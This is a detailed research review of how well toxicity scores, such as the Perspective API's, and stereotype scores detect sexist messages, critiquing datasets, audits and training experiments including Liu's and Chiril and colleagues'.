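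In the same audit, the Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful messages across all the groups in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Its overall AUC was 0.83, so it ranked hateful messages above the others fairly well but scored most of them below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them but added some false alarms.

These AUCs are much higher than Samory and colleagues' results would suggest, probably because the tests cover different kinds of messages. Hate speech is more extreme than most sexism, and few people would class "Women should be cherished and protected by men" as hate. Researchers looking for contempt for women can expect a toxicity score to rank messages usefully, but the audit doesn't show that this holds for condescension or praise for traditional roles.

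### A toxicity measure for whole communities

Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism*, combined toxicity with the gender slant of words to get a single number for how sexist a forum is, without judging each message in it. They trained their own toxicity detector instead of using the Perspective API.

Their indicator multiplies three values for each adjective in a forum:

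- the share of the sentences containing it that the detector labels toxic
- the share of other adjectives that it outnumbers
- how much closer it is to words such as "woman" and "mother" than to words such as "man" and "father", measured with embeddings trained on that forum

Suppose that 40% of the sentences containing "casual" are toxic, the word is more common than 90% of adjectives, and it leans towards the female words by 0.2. Its value is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.072. The forum's toxicity towards women is the average value of all adjectives that lean female. Because the embeddings come from the forum, the indicator can pick up meanings specific to that forum. For example, on r/TheRedPill, a forum about seducing women, "casual" often appears in advice about using women for sex.

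Ghafouri and colleagues tested their indicator on ten artificial collections, made by adding growing shares of comments that people had labelled misogynistic to harmless comments. They summarise their validation as a 93% correlation, which is between the indicator and the share of misogynistic comments and is not a measure of accuracy in recognising sexist forums. Their detailed results give correlations above 97% for this test and above 95% for a second one that used comments from r/TheRedPill.

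A high correlation here is weaker evidence than it seems, because the starting comments came from the non-toxic part of the detector's data. Each sexist comment added therefore made the collection ruder as well as more sexist, and an indicator that responded only to rudeness would probably have risen too. Adding rude comments unrelated to women would show whether the gender slant adds anything, but the validation did not include this test.

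The results for real forums are similarly ambiguous. r/IncelTear, where people post misogynistic comments in order to mock them, scored high for toxicity towards women, so the indicator does not separate quoting sexism from endorsing it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn moderators against using a forum's score to judge individual comments. The indicator is more promising for comparing forums of the same kind, or following one over time, than for finding sexist messages.

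### Newer moderation tools

In the 2025 audit, OpenAI's moderation service missed 33.2% of ToxiGen's hateful messages, less than half the share the Perspective API missed, and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the non-hateful ones. On a second collection of implicit hate, made up of posts by real people, OpenAI's service missed 53.4% of the hateful posts and the Perspective API missed 55%. The audit doesn't report separate results for polite sexism, and hate speech collections are a poor source of examples of it.

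*Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) tests language models on sexist and misogynistic comments from GitHub, where programmers share code. The models often missed sarcastic or subtle comments, such as "nice try, leave coding to the pros", and tended to call a comment neutral when the harm was only implied. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) also reports that moderators based on language models had trouble with implicit gender bias. Both studies predate the current generation of models, so they don't show how well the best tools of late 2026 would do.

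Part of the problem may lie in what the tools aim to measure. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to the Perspective API, was trained on comments that Jigsaw published, so it inherits the Perspective API's concept of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma instead apply a policy that the user writes. A researcher could give them a definition of benevolent sexism, which was not possible with the Perspective API. But the results would depend on the policy's wording, and two studies with different policies would not be measuring the same thing.

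### Silent retraining and closure

Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 survey reports that many older studies of hate speech or political incivility used the toxicity score without mentioning that it measures something else. Gervais and co-authors (2025), cited in the survey, compared the scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress and found that no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. A study that infers a decline in sexism from falling toxicity scores makes the same mistake, since people may have become more polite about their sexism.

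Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a public list of changes. Pozzobon and co-authors (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments for testing language models. About 10,000 fragments changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Two studies using the same threshold can therefore label the same text differently, and the threshold that Samory and colleagues tuned around 2020 may be wrong for later scores.

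The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

After that date, researchers can reanalyse old scores but can't produce new ones. To preserve a reference point, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results. Their archive includes the 20,000 comments from the SemEval-2023 competition and the sentences on which Liu trained the stereotype models. Anyone can therefore compare a new stereotype score with toxicity on the SemEval comments, although Kirk and colleagues chose some of those comments based on their toxicity scores.

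The archive doesn't include the Call Me Sexist messages, so researchers have only the scores published with the dataset, which come from an older version of the model. They can repeat a comparison on the existing messages, but they can't score new minimal edits on the same scale. Comparing the API's performance on these messages and on the SemEval comments would also be unreliable, because a difference could come from the retraining.

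Researchers who still have access could measure that effect before the service closes by rescoring all 13,631 messages and comparing the new scores with the published ones. At the standard limit of one request per second, the rescoring would take less than four hours.

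## Stereotype scores and toxicity scores compared on the same messages

Liu compared the stereotype score with the toxicity score in 2024, using the messages and toxicity scores in the Call Me Sexist dataset.

### Liu's comparison

Liu's three models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) gave stereotype scores to messages from the dataset of 13,631 messages, 1,809 of them sexist. For each model, Liu drew a scatter plot with stereotype scores on the horizontal axis and toxicity scores on the vertical axis. The plots show a random sample, apparently 400 sexist and 400 non-sexist messages, though Liu's wording could also mean 400 in all.

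In all three plots, the sexist messages lie mostly on the right, where stereotype scores are high, and the non-sexist ones mostly on the left. The toxicity scores of the two classes overlap too much to tell the classes apart, as Samory and colleagues had also found. Messages with high toxicity scores also tend to have high stereotype scores. Liu concludes that the stereotype score is "a more effective ranking score than toxicity scores" for this purpose. In the introduction, Liu writes more cautiously that stereotype scores may distinguish sexist statements from others "to some extent".

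The models gave higher scores to sexist tweets than to the others, even though they had never been trained on messages labelled for sexism, only on short sentences written to order, most of them about race or professions. The agreement between the three models is weaker support than it seems, because all three learned from the same two annotators' judgements and would share any bias in them.

### What the two classes contain

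The sexist and non-sexist messages in this dataset differ in more than sexism. A data sheet that Fröhling, Sen and Soldner wrote for *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) gives the number of messages from each source. The last column shows how many of them are minimal edits.

| Source | Messages | Sexist | Not sexist | Minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" tweets | 1,257 | 290 | 967 | 579 |
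| "Benevolent" tweets | 1,080 | 189 | 891 | 402 |
| "Call me sexist, but" tweets | 2,431 | 790 | 1,641 | 1,151 |
| Questionnaire items | 878 | 540 | 338 | 135 |
| "Other" tweets | 7,985 | 0 | 7,985 | 25 |
| Total | 13,631 | 1,809 | 11,822 | 2,292 |

The "other" tweets are those that Waseem and Hovy labelled neither racist nor sexist. Excluding minimal edits, there are 7,960 of them, or 67% of the non-sexist class. Minimal edits make up about 19% of the class, and the remaining 13% or so are original tweets and questionnaire items that are not sexist.

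These counts show roughly which kinds of messages Liu plotted. A random sample of 400 sexist messages would contain, on average, 175 from the "call me sexist, but" search, 119 questionnaire items, 64 "hostile" tweets and 42 "benevolent" ones. A random sample of 400 non-sexist messages would contain about 269 "other" tweets, many about subjects such as a television cooking contest. The plots therefore mostly compare opinions about women and men with remarks on other subjects.

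A score that only detects the topic would do well in such a comparison. The AUC against a mixed class is the average of the AUCs against its parts, weighted by their size. Suppose a score ranks sexist messages above "other" tweets in 95% of pairs, but does no better than chance against the remaining non-sexist messages. Its overall AUC would be 0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.80. The score would look like a good detector of sexism, even though it could not tell a sexist remark about women from a harmless one.

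A simple check for gender words would do well on the 40 published rows where the toxicity score had an AUC of 0.59. All four sexist messages contain an ordinary gender word, such as "women", "man" or "female", but only 8 of the 36 non-sexist messages do, not counting slurs and names of body parts. If each sexist message is paired with each non-sexist one, a detector that checked only for such words would rank the sexist message higher in 112 of the 144 pairs and tie in the other 32, for an AUC of 0.89 with each tie counted as half. Four sexist messages are too few for a reliable estimate, but Liu didn't compare the stereotype score with a gender-word baseline, so it is unknown whether the stereotype score does any better.

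Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed that differences in topic can mislead a classifier. They trained one on Waseem and Hovy's collection, the source of the "hostile" and "other" tweets, and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. Many of the sexist tweets in the collection are about whether women are suited to commentating on football, so the classifier had learned to treat football as a sign of abuse. When they removed 25 such topic words from the data, the macro-F1 on the collection fell from 80% to 75%.

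The collection is also narrow in authorship and topic. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that two accounts posted more than 70% of the collection's sexist tweets, and that most of the sexist tweets relate to debates over an Australian television show.

Liu's models weren't trained on these tweets, so they can't have learned the same shortcuts. But the difference in subject could still improve their results if their scores rise whenever a message makes a general statement about women.

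### Whether any mention of women raises the score

Liu's training sentences include some harmless ones about individual women, which annotators scored low. "My sister is sometimes my friend", for example, has a score of −0.44. The models could therefore have learned that mentioning a woman is not enough for a high score. But Liu's published sample contains no harmless statements about women as a group, such as the questionnaire item "Women have the right to compete with men in every sphere of economic activity". If such sentences are also rare in the full training set, the models may have learned to treat general claims about women as stereotypes.

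Another of Liu's experiments shows that the group named in a sentence does affect the score. Liu's models scored all 1,508 sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs, where the two sentences differ only in the words for the group. For gender and six of the eight other kinds of bias, sentences about the disadvantaged group scored higher on average than the matching sentences about the advantaged group. Liu regards this as a sign that the scores work. It may be, because changing "women" to "men" often turns a familiar stereotype into a claim few people believe. But the averages for disadvantaged groups would also be higher if the models gave higher scores to the words for those groups.

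Similar detectors make this kind of mistake. Shejole and Bhattacharyya found that one detector, trained on an extended collection of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs sentences, labelled "Man went to the mosque" a stereotype. Liu's models are different, but they were trained on the same two sources. One way to check them would be to score neutral sentences about women as a group and see whether the scores are as low as those for neutral sentences about anything else.

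The minimal edits in the dataset offer a fairer comparison than the "other" tweets. GESIS, the German social science institute that publishes the dataset, says the edits were added because non-sexist data often differ from sexist data in topic and civility. But one message labelled not sexist, evidently an edit, begins "I don't think Polynesians can make tough military decisions". It expresses a strong stereotype, so a good stereotype measure should score it high, but a test of sexism detection would count a high score as an error. Liu's score covers stereotypes about race, religion and professions as well as gender, so it doesn't show by itself which group a message is about.

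### Messages with low toxicity scores

Researchers need an alternative to toxicity scores mainly to detect polite sexism, and Liu's description of the plots raises doubt about whether stereotype scores can do this. Liu writes that stereotype scores were "not significantly different" for messages with lower toxicity scores, although the paper reports no significance test.

Liu may mean that polite sexist messages and polite non-sexist messages had similar stereotype scores. In that case, most of the separation in the plots comes from rude messages, and the stereotype score adds little where the toxicity score fails. Or Liu may mean only that the stereotype scores of polite messages cover the whole range, while those of rude messages tend to be high. The stereotype score could then still separate polite sexist messages from polite non-sexist ones. The second reading fits Liu's conclusion better,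 but only a separate AUC for messages with low toxicity scores could show which is correct.

Much sexism is polite, so a toxicity score may miss it. Most tweets in every set that Samory and colleagues relabelled were civil. The *GerMS-AT Dataset*, a collection of 7,984 newspaper forum comments from the Austrian research institute OFAI, contains few sexist remarks with strong language or swear words. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), human labellers found sexism in 66 of 139 speeches that took a position for, against or on both sides, and in 38 of those 66 the sexism was only benevolent. A toxicity score would probably find little in such speeches, and whether a stereotype score would do better is unknown.

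The Call Me Sexist dataset is not ideal for this comparison. Fröhling and co-authors write that it can't cover sexism in the form of patronising behaviour towards women. They add that Twitter may have deleted some of the worst "call me sexist, but" tweets before Samory and colleagues collected them, and that some writers probably deleted their own after a backlash. The missing tweets were probably ruder on average than those that remain, so their absence puts the toxicity score at a disadvantage. The stereotype score's lead might be smaller in a sample of tweets collected as soon as they were posted.

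### How good a detector the plots imply

Liu reports no AUC, F1 or threshold, and a visible shift in a scatter plot can occur at very different levels of performance. If the stereotype scores of sexist and non-sexist messages form two bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(*d* ÷ √2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

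With a threshold halfway between the averages, the detector's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of non-sexist messages it does not flag) both equal Φ(*d* ÷ 2). The table shows the results for four values of *d*, with precision calculated for a balanced sample and for the whole dataset, where 13.3% of messages are sexist.

| Gap between averages (*d*) | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity | Precision, half sexist | Precision, 13.3% sexist |
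|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | 60% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 69% | 69% | 26% |
| 1.7 | 0.89 | 80% | 80% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 45% |

In the first row, the two clouds of points would overlap heavily, but a reader might still notice that one lies further to the right. Liu's descriptions of the plots suggest a larger gap, but don't include its size.

The third row shows how a fairly good detector's results depend on the share of sexist messages. In a plot of 400 sexist and 400 non-sexist messages, it would flag 320 of the sexist ones and 80 of the others, so 80% of the flagged messages would be sexist. In the whole dataset, it would flag 1,447 of the 1,809 sexist messages and 2,364 of the 11,822 others, so only 38% of the flagged messages would be sexist, and its macro-F1 would be 0.69.

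On a platform where 1% of posts are sexist, the same detector would have a precision of about 4%, so a moderator would have to read about 25 flagged posts to find one sexist post. A social scientist who counted the flagged posts would estimate that 21% of posts were sexist. Correcting that estimate requires error rates measured on the same platform, because a detector that distinguishes sexist posts from unrelated tweets well may do much worse in a forum where people often discuss women.

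A balanced sample is reasonable for a plot, since 1,809 points would be hard to see among 11,822 others. It also doesn't favour either score, because both are computed on the same messages. But readers can't tell from it how useful the stereotype score would be for finding sexist messages in practice.

### The hate speech result

Liu supports the finding on sexism with a similar one on hate speech. All three models gave higher average stereotype scores to hate speech than to other comments in ETHOS, a collection of 998 YouTube and Reddit comments. Liu concludes that stereotype scores can distinguish hate speech from other comments.

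The ETHOS result is weaker support than it appears, because Liu doesn't compare the stereotype score with toxicity on that dataset. Hartmann and colleagues' audit found that toxicity scores do well on hate speech, so even a large difference in stereotype scores wouldn't show that the stereotype score is the better choice. Negative wording could also explain some of the difference, as it may for Liu's film reviews, so the result doesn't show that the score would detect a kindly worded belief that women need protection.

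Liu also compared the scores of 433 hateful comments grouped by target. In all three models, comments about race had the highest scores, which Liu attributes to the annotators, and comments about disability had the lowest. Another possible explanation is the training data. About half of the sentences concern race, and Liu didn't select any from the disability category of CrowS-Pairs, so the models may have recognised fewer of the stereotypes about disabled people. Either way, the ranking doesn't show that hate speech about race contains more stereotypes, and the same problem affects any comparison of stereotype scores for sexist and racist messages.

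### Since 2024

As of December 2026, no one seems to have replicated Liu's comparison or otherwise tested a stereotype score and a toxicity score on the same sexist messages. Researchers have developed new measures of stereotype strength, but have tested them on other material.

The closest study is *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025). A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, identifies features of a sentence's wording, and a formula converts them into a score. The formula was fitted to human ratings from best-worst scaling, the method Liu used. Scores based on the model's reading of the features differed by only 0.03 on average from scores based on human annotations of the same features. The scores agreed less closely with the human ratings of stereotype strength, which covered a wider range, especially at the low end. The new score therefore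 separates mild sentences less well than people do, a drawback for detecting sexism because most non-sexist messages should be at the low end. The test used sentences from CrowS-Pairs, not sexist and non-sexist messages, so it doesn't show whether the new score would detect sexism better than a toxicity score.

Liu's plots are therefore still the only direct evidence. Most sexist texts in the dataset are stated opinions, and most non-sexist texts are unrelated tweets. At most, the plots show that in this dataset, sexist messages tend to have higher stereotype scores, while toxicity scores separate the two classes poorly. They don't show that the stereotype score works better than a search for gender words, or that it works on polite sexism.

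A more informative test would be easy to run. Liu published the code, training the models took about twelve minutes on a single graphics card, and the dataset is free after registration and already contains the toxicity scores. The test would calculate the AUC of the stereotype score, the toxicity score and a gender-word baseline, first against all the non-sexist messages and then against the 3,862 that remain after removing the unedited "other" tweets. Repeating this for messages with low toxicity scores would show whether the stereotype score detects sexism that the toxicity score misses.

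## Training experiments that add stereotype information to sexism detectors

Liu used the stereotype score alone, without any training on sexist messages. A score that detects sexism poorly on its own could still improve a detector trained on thousands of labelled messages. To test this, researchers train a detector with and without stereotype information and compare how well the two versions do on new messages.

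Comparing a detector trained with stereotype information to one trained without it shows whether that information helps only if the two are otherwise identical. The gain must also exceed the difference between two training runs of the same detector, since random starting values affect the result. Finally, the gain must be larger than the gain from adding some other kind of information, such as whether a message is positive or negative. Otherwise it may come from the extra training material and have nothing to do with stereotypes.

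When adding stereotype information doesn't improve a detector, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. A detector trained on enough examples may already classify "women can't drive" as sexist, so a stereotype label on the same sentence adds nothing. Stereotypes could therefore account for many of the sexist messages even if labelling them doesn't improve the detector.

### Tags, scores and joint training

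The simplest method adds the stereotype information to the text. Researchers first run a separate stereotype detector on each message, then add a tag such as "stereotype" to the end of every message it flags. The sexism detector processes the tag like any other word and learns from the labelled examples how much weight to give it.

Researchers can instead add a stereotype score inside the sexism detector. Models such as BERT turn a message into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a final layer calculates the label from that list. Researchers append the score to the list before it reaches the final layer. A score can distinguish mild stereotypes from strong ones, unlike a yes-or-no tag, but both methods pass the stereotype detector's mistakes on to the sexism detector.

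In joint training, also called multi-task learning, one model learns to detect sexism and stereotypes at the same time. The two tasks share most of the model but have separate output layers, and training on either task adjusts the shared part. If both tasks depend on similar features of language, training on one should improve performance on the other.

Lavergne, Saini and colleagues (2020), in *TheNorth @ HaSpeeDe 2*, trained a model jointly to detect hate speech and stereotypes, using 6,839 Italian tweets labelled for both. Macro-F1 for hate speech rose from 0.790 to 0.809 on 1,263 test tweets but fell from 0.671 to 0.660 on 500 newspaper headlines.

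The improvement on tweets came mostly from fewer false alarms. Among tweets without stereotypes, the jointly trained model raised 28 fewer false alarms and missed one more hateful tweet. Among tweets with stereotypes, it raised three fewer false alarms but missed seven more hateful tweets. Lavergne and colleagues suggest that it had learned to classify messages that lack the features of a stereotype as not hateful. A sexism detector that did the same could perform badly, because at least 65% of the sexist comments in the SemEval-2023 collection are outside the subcategories closest to stereotypes.

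### A French collection labelled for stereotypes

The most direct test on sexism is the 2021 study by Chiril and colleagues. To get tweets labelled for stereotypes, they took 9,282 from a larger French collection that they had gathered using words such as *femme* ("woman"), the names of politicians, and hashtags about sexism. Two master's students, a woman and a man, marked stereotypes about physical characteristics ("Short hair for a girl it's a bad idea"), behaviour, and activities ("Never marry a woman who cannot cook"). The two students agreed well (kappa = 0.79). Only 792 tweets (8.53%) contained a stereotype, including tweets that criticised one, and about half of the 792 concerned activities.

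To get more examples, Chiril and colleagues used SentenceBERT, a program that measures how similar two sentences are, to find the tweets closest to the known stereotypes. They automatically labelled these tweets as stereotypes, which added 2,241 French tweets and 1,914 English ones from a misogyny detection competition. For example, the search matched a French joke about women and kitchen windows with an English joke that brides wear white to match the kitchen appliances.

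They also replaced stereotyped words with category names, so that the model would learn general concepts instead of rare words. For example, *bavarde* ("talkative") and *commère* ("gossip") both became "behavioural characteristics". They used ConceptNet, a network of words linked by meaning, to extend their initial list of 130 French words to 1,993 French and English entries.

The best stereotype detector had a macro-F1 of 0.729. Its precision (0.726) and recall (0.731), averaged over the two classes, imply that it found only about half of the stereotypes and that about half of the tweets it flagged contained none. The averages are higher because they include its scores on tweets without stereotypes, which make up more than nine in ten. It often missed tweets that criticised a stereotype by stating it alongside its opposite. It also wrongly flagged a remark that you have only one mother and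 love only one woman, so you should support only one football club.

### The effect on sexism detection

Chiril and colleagues then trained sexism detectors on their separate collection of 11,834 French tweets, keeping 20% for testing. About a third of the tweets have sexist content, but most of those tweets report sexism rather than express it, so the experiment mainly tests whether a detector can find tweets about sexist remarks or acts.

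The baseline was the best existing detector for French. It combines BERT with features such as opinion words and replaces names of places and people with general terms. Most of the joint models use AngryBERT, a design for training one model on hate speech detection and related tasks together.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without stereotype information | 0.865 | 0.787 | 0.824 |
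| Tag for whether there is a stereotype | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.776 |
| Tag for the type of stereotype | 0.835 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| Joint training, Lavergne and colleagues' design | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.775 |
| AngryBERT without word replacement | 0.725 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| AngryBERT, words replaced in the stereotype tweets | 0.733 | 0.737 | 0.735 |
| AngryBERT, words replaced in the sexism tweets | 0.839 | 0.816 | 0.827 |

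The two tags and plain joint training all did worse than the baseline. This doesn't prove that the tags were useless, because the baseline has extra features and replacements of its own, and the comparison leaves out a plain BERT with neither those nor the tags. The tags may have improved a weaker detector. They were also unreliable, because the stereotype detector missed or wrongly flagged many stereotypes.

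The best joint model beat the baseline by only 0.003 in overall F. F1 on the sexist class rose more, from 0.773 to 0.805, but if overall F is the average of the two classes' scores, F1 on the non-sexist tweets must have fallen from about 0.87 to about 0.85. Recall rose and precision fell by similar amounts, which suggests that the joint model labeled more tweets as sexist. Lowering the baseline's threshold might have had the same effect, but Chiril and colleagues did not test this.

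The sexist-class scores are also hard to reconcile with the overall figures. An average recall of 0.816 means that the recalls on the two classes add up to 1.632. When about a third of the tweets are sexist, the highest F1 on the sexist class that this allows is 2 × 0.632 ÷ 1.632, or 0.77, from a detector that flags no harmless tweets and catches 63.2% of the sexist ones. The reported F1 is higher, at 0.805. The baseline's figures have the same problem. Either the test set had a much larger share of sexist tweets than the whole collection, or the two sets of figures were calculated differently, so the gain of 0.032 is uncertain.

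Word replacement made a much larger difference than 0.003. AngryBERT scored 0.735 when Chiril and colleagues replaced words in the stereotype tweets and 0.827 when they replaced them in the sexism tweets. The replaced words are associated with gender stereotypes, so replacing them also adds a kind of stereotype information, but it comes from a word list and not from learning to detect stereotypes. Training a detector with the replacements but without the stereotype task would have separated the two effects. The joint model also had an advantage unrelated to stereotypes, because the automatically labelled examples included English tweets from a misogyny competition, some of them plainly sexist.

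Chiril and colleagues report that the best model's lead over the baseline was statistically significant (p < 0.05) on McNemar's test, which compares two detectors using only the tweets that one got right and the other got wrong. The test treats both trained detectors as fixed, so it doesn't show whether the lead would remain if they were retrained. They also reported test scores for several joint models, and the best of these scores is likely to be slightly higher than the same model would get on new tweets.

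Their analysis of the remaining errors gives another reason for caution. Of the tweets that the detector misclassified, 59% were sexist tweets it had missed, and only 7% of those contained a stereotype. Correcting all of the missed stereotypes would therefore have removed only about 4% of the errors (0.59 × 0.07). Joint training may already have corrected others, since the analysis covers only the mistakes left after training. One missed tweet joked that the politician Ségolène Royal was lucky because they don't eat turkey at the Poles, which relies on wordplay and makes no claim about women. Among the false alarms, 57% contained hashtags normally used to discuss sexism, such as #BalanceTonPorc in a complaint about pastry chefs.

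In Chiril and colleagues' experiments, one combination of joint training and word replacement did about as well overall as the best existing detector and may have caught more sexist tweets. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that sexism detection "can definitively benefit" from stereotype detection.

Joint training doesn't reliably improve sexism detection, even when the tasks are closely related. In *LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Chernyshev, Garanina and colleagues, 2023), it did about as well as ordinary training at separating sexist comments from others, noticeably better at sorting sexist comments into broad categories, and worse at sorting them into fine ones.

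### Joint training on bias and stereotypes

Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, tested whether learning to detect stereotypes helps a model detect bias, a task similar to sexism detection. They define bias as unfair discrimination for or against a person, a group or a set of ideas. Three annotators labelled 5,012 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for both bias and stereotypes. They agreed less on bias (kappa 0.62) than on stereotypes (0.77), which suggests that bias was harder to judge.

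Training models to detect bias and stereotypes together usually helped, but the benefit depended on the model and on how the researchers combined the tasks. With two output layers, one for each task, macro-F1 for bias rose from 0.730 to 0.743 for Llama-3.1-8b, from 0.720 to 0.756 for Mistral-7b and from 0.741 to 0.774 for RoBERTa, but fell from 0.741 to 0.734 for Gemma-7b. Gemma's score rose to 0.750 when it instead chose among four combined labels (bias, stereotype, both or neither).

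Tomar and colleagues also ran the control experiment that the French study lacks. They trained models to detect bias in ToxicBias, a collection of online comments, along with a second task, either stereotype detection or sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). The table gives the macro-F1 for bias detection.

| Model | Bias alone | With sentiment | With stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
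| RoBERTa | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| ALBERT | 0.554 | 0.596 | 0.610 |
| BERT | 0.581 | 0.622 | 0.641 |

Stereotypes helped more than sentiment in all three models. But sentiment alone produced 45% of the gain for RoBERTa, 68% for BERT and 76% for ALBERT, so a large part of the benefit was not specific to stereotypes. Tomar and colleagues attribute the sentiment gain to the large amount of hate speech in ToxicBias, since hate speech is mostly negative. This could also explain part of the stereotype gain.

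The largest gain came on BABE, a dataset labelled for media bias, where Llama's score rose from 0.739 to 0.842 after joint training with stereotype data. Mistral and Gemma also improved by about 0.10, while ALBERT got worse. Because media bias often has nothing to do with stereotypes, gains this large suggest that the extra training itself helped the larger models.

The results provide little evidence about sexism detection because the dataset's bias labels would often be wrong as sexism labels. The dataset labels "Women don't know how to drive" as a stereotype but not as bias, although the claim fits the dictionary definition of sexism. A model that learned these labels well would therefore classify a familiar sexist claim as unbiased. The dataset labels a sentence in which Sally "screamed like a little girl" as bias but not as a stereotype. Tomar and colleagues also combine gender with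 race, religion and other subjects, and don't report how much joint training helped on gender alone.

### A score added to the detector's vector

Liu tested the stereotype score as an addition to hate speech detectors, not sexism detectors. For each detector, Liu appended the score to the model's vector for the message, and a simple final layer made the decision. The first test used 20% of the comments in ETHOS, or about 200, as test messages, so each comment changes accuracy by about half a percentage point.

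| Model | Accuracy without the score | Accuracy with the score | Difference in comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.0% | 80.5% | +1 |
| DistilBERT | 81.0% | 79.5% | −3 |
| RoBERTa | 80.0% | 81.5% | +3 |
| ALBERT | 64.0% | 77.0% | +26 |
| XLNet | 80.5% | 81.5% | +2 |

Four of the five models improved, but three of those classified at most three more comments correctly. ALBERT's large gain probably reflects a poor training run without the score, because labelling every comment as not hateful would have been right about 57% of the time. Liu describes the results as averages over several random splits of the data, but all ten accuracies are exact multiples of 1/200, as one would expect from a single split. They may therefore be less stable than averages would be.

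Liu's second collection, HSOL, contains 24,783 tweets, and adding the stereotype score improved all five models on it. BERT's F1 rose from 0.674 to 0.728, but RoBERTa's rose only from 0.726 to 0.730 and DistilBERT's from 0.722 to 0.729. Tweets in HSOL are labeled as hate speech, offensive, or neither, and Liu counted the offensive ones as not hateful. The detector therefore had to distinguish abuse of a group from rudeness, a distinction that toxicity scores also struggle to make when used to detect sexism. The consistent gains are a reason to try the same method on sexist messages. But Liu didn't test whether a toxicity or sentiment score would have helped just as much, and a stereotype score that rises with negative wording could improve hate speech detection without adding any information about stereotypes.

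Rehman, Shah and Kumar (2025), in *An Adaptive Supervised Contrastive Learning Framework for Implicit Sexism Detection*, built a sexism detector and appended scores for toxicity, sentiment and emotion, but not stereotypes, to its vector. The detector outperformed earlier systems on two collections, but it also used a new training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scores contributed.

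A toxicity score can mislead a sexism detector. The toxicity model gave 0.96 to "Im a Sagittarius so I hate Sagittarius women", a joke that mentions hate and women but is hardly an attack on women. Adding a stereotype score to the same detector, then removing each score in turn, would show directly which one improves detection more.

### Stereotype cues from a language model

A language model can supply stereotype information without being trained on labelled stereotypes. Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) used one this way in the EXIST 2026 competition, which asked teams to detect sexism in memes and TikTok videos. One program described each meme's image in words. From this description and the meme's text, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, answered three yes-or-no questions: one about stereotyping and male dominance, one about objectification, and one about hatred or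 non-sexual violence towards women. The detector used the answers along with information about the image, the text and the people who had labelled the meme.

Chaviaras and colleagues chose among versions of the detector by how closely its probabilities matched the proportion of labellers who called each meme sexist. Adding the three answers raised the development score on this measure from −0.473 to −0.448, where higher is better. The score fell to −0.505 with ten questions, which covered irony, the author's intention and all the competition's categories of sexism.

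About half of the gain remained on the official test of 1,053 new memes, where the score was −0.463 with the three answers and −0.475 without them. The answers slightly improved the detector's probabilities but not its yes-or-no decisions, for which F1 was 0.708 with them and 0.709 without. On videos, similar questions lowered the development score from 0.038 to 0.001, perhaps because a description of a still image misses speech and events.

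The experiment can't isolate the effect of stereotypes, because Chaviaras and colleagues added all three answers at once. The questions also closely follow the competition's own categories of sexism, so answering yes to any of them almost amounts to labeling the meme sexist. Any improvement might come from this extra judgment about sexism, whether or not the meme contains a stereotype. The cues also depend on a description of the image as well as the words, so the results may not carry over to plain text.

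The detector's mistakes still show why information beyond rudeness could be useful. It gave a probability of 0.86 to a meme that insults a man as "a bitch", but only 0.13 to one that politely compares someone's stepmother to a cow. The comparison is demeaning but makes no claim about what women are like, so a question about traditional gender roles probably wouldn't detect it either.

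## Tests with edited sentences and studies of detectors' mistakes

Scores in training experiments show how often a detector is right, but not what it bases its labels on. It may be using a shortcut, such as a message's topic. Researchers look for shortcuts by changing a message slightly and checking whether the detector's label changes, or by reading the messages that detectors get wrong.

### What a small edit reveals

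Removing one word from "women are usually not as smart as men" gives "women are usually as smart as men". The sentence is now harmless, but a detector that relies on topic, tone or gender words gives both versions the same label.

On a test set of 100 such pairs, the gender-word baseline would flag all 200 sentences, giving it a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 on the sexist class. It would label no sentence non-sexist, so its F1 on that class would be 0 and its macro-F1 0.33. The same baseline reached 0.73 on the older tweets.

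A toxicity score should also do badly on this pair because both sentences are polite, but a stereotype score should do better because the edit removes the stereotype. Liu doesn't compare edited messages with their originals.

### How crowdworkers edited the messages

Samory and colleagues paid crowdworkers 20 cents per edit to make sexist messages harmless but still coherent, with as few changes as possible. They told the workers whether each message had been labelled sexist for its content or its phrasing. The workers turned 1,303 messages into 2,247 edited versions, half of them from the "call me sexist, but" tweets. Labellers then judged the edits using the same codebook, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that were still labelled sexist.

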